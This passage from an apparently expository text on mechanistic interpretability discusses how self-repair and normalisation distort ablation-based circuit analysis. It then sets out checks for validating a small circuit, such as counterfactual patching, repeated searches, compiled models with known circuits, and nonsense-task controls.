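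As with opposing neurons in an MLP block, a circuit that keeps P and holds N at zero scores too high (2.0 against 0.6). Self-repair can therefore make a neuron look less important when it is ablated alone, and raise the score of a circuit that keeps that neuron but leaves out the ones opposing it.

Normalisation adds to the effect. In the earlier example with a stream of length 10, removing a node that supplies 3 of the 6 units would lower the answer from 0.6 to 0.3 if the scale stayed the same. But removing the node also shortens the stream, so normalisation scales up the remaining signal and the answer falls only to 0.35.

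*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) warns that ablation can mischaracterize a node's role as well as underestimate its effect. Earlier studies identified compensating nodes by ablating one node and looking for others that changed. But a neuron that changes in such a test may be one that opposes the ablated node in normal operation, as N does, rather than a backup that acts only when the node fails.

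Self-repair also makes neurons harder to label. *The Hydra Effect* suggests that neurons which cancel earlier outputs may have no clear meaning in terms of the text, because they respond to the model's own intermediate results. Ablating a neuron together with the neurons suspected of compensating for it is a better test of necessity, but the researcher has to identify the compensating neurons first.

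### Checks on a small circuit

Several checks can make a claim about a circuit more convincing, and each has a different blind spot.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual patching | Dependence on artificial values such as zeros | Missing nodes that carry the same information on both prompts |
| Repeated searches with different seeds | An arbitrary choice among several passing circuits | A mistake that every search makes |
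| New kinds of input | A shortcut that works only on the search prompts | Another circuit that agrees on the new inputs too |
| Predicted effects of new interventions | A node with a different role in the full model | Omitted nodes that the intervention does not involve |
| Models with a known circuit | A search method that misses or invents nodes | Failures that occur only in ordinary trained models |

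Counterfactual patching keeps each value realistic, but the combination can still be unrealistic, since some nodes process one prompt while others hold values from another. In Geng and colleagues' restoration experiment, half of the misranked pairs came from activations of other prompts. Gao and colleagues raise a different objection, using a task where the model has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching would overlook the nodes that copy the name. They found that patching made good scores easier to get but gave less satisfactory circuits. Using both patching and mean ablation would show which nodes depend on the choice of method.

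Repeated searches are most informative when the researcher compares both the neurons in each circuit and how each circuit behaves on new inputs. The five-seed check by Haider and colleagues mainly supports their choice of heads. Agreement between searches is weak evidence on its own, because every search for the smallest circuit in the five-neuron example would return {A}. Two circuits that give opposite answers on new prompts can't both describe the model on those prompts, so disagreement is easier to interpret.

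Researchers need to test the circuit on new inputs for which the likely explanations predict different outputs, such as the prompts with two men or two women in the simplified IOI task. To choose these inputs, they have to guess what the shortcut might be, so this check works best after someone has interpreted the circuit.

Researchers should test an intervention in the full model and state the expected direction and rough size of its effect in advance. In the quote circuit, for example, reversing coordinate 460 at the opening quote should make the model predict the other closing quote. If it does, the coordinate affects the answer in the expected way, but other neurons may carry the same signal. A simpler preliminary test compares each node's activation in the circuit with its activation in the full model. The replication used this comparison to find nodes whose roles had changed.

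A model with a known circuit lets researchers check a search method's output directly, but the correct circuit can still depend on the ablation. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer compiled from a program that computes what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One edge carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The edge belongs in the circuit if the ablation sets it to zero, which destroys this information, but not if the ablation patches in its value from another input, which leaves the information intact. Three search methods that used patching, or an approximation to it, appeared to make errors when judged against the circuit for zero ablation. When all three were adapted to work on edges and judged against the circuit for patching, they recovered it perfectly.

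The nonsense task from the replication is another useful control, and it doesn't require a known circuit. A researcher can run the same search for a behaviour that the full model does not have and compare the sizes of the two circuits. If the real behaviour takes ten nodes and the nonsense behaviour takes thousands, the first circuit is unlikely to be an artefact of the search. But if the nonsense behaviour takes only 30, the small size of the first circuit is weak evidence that the model uses it.
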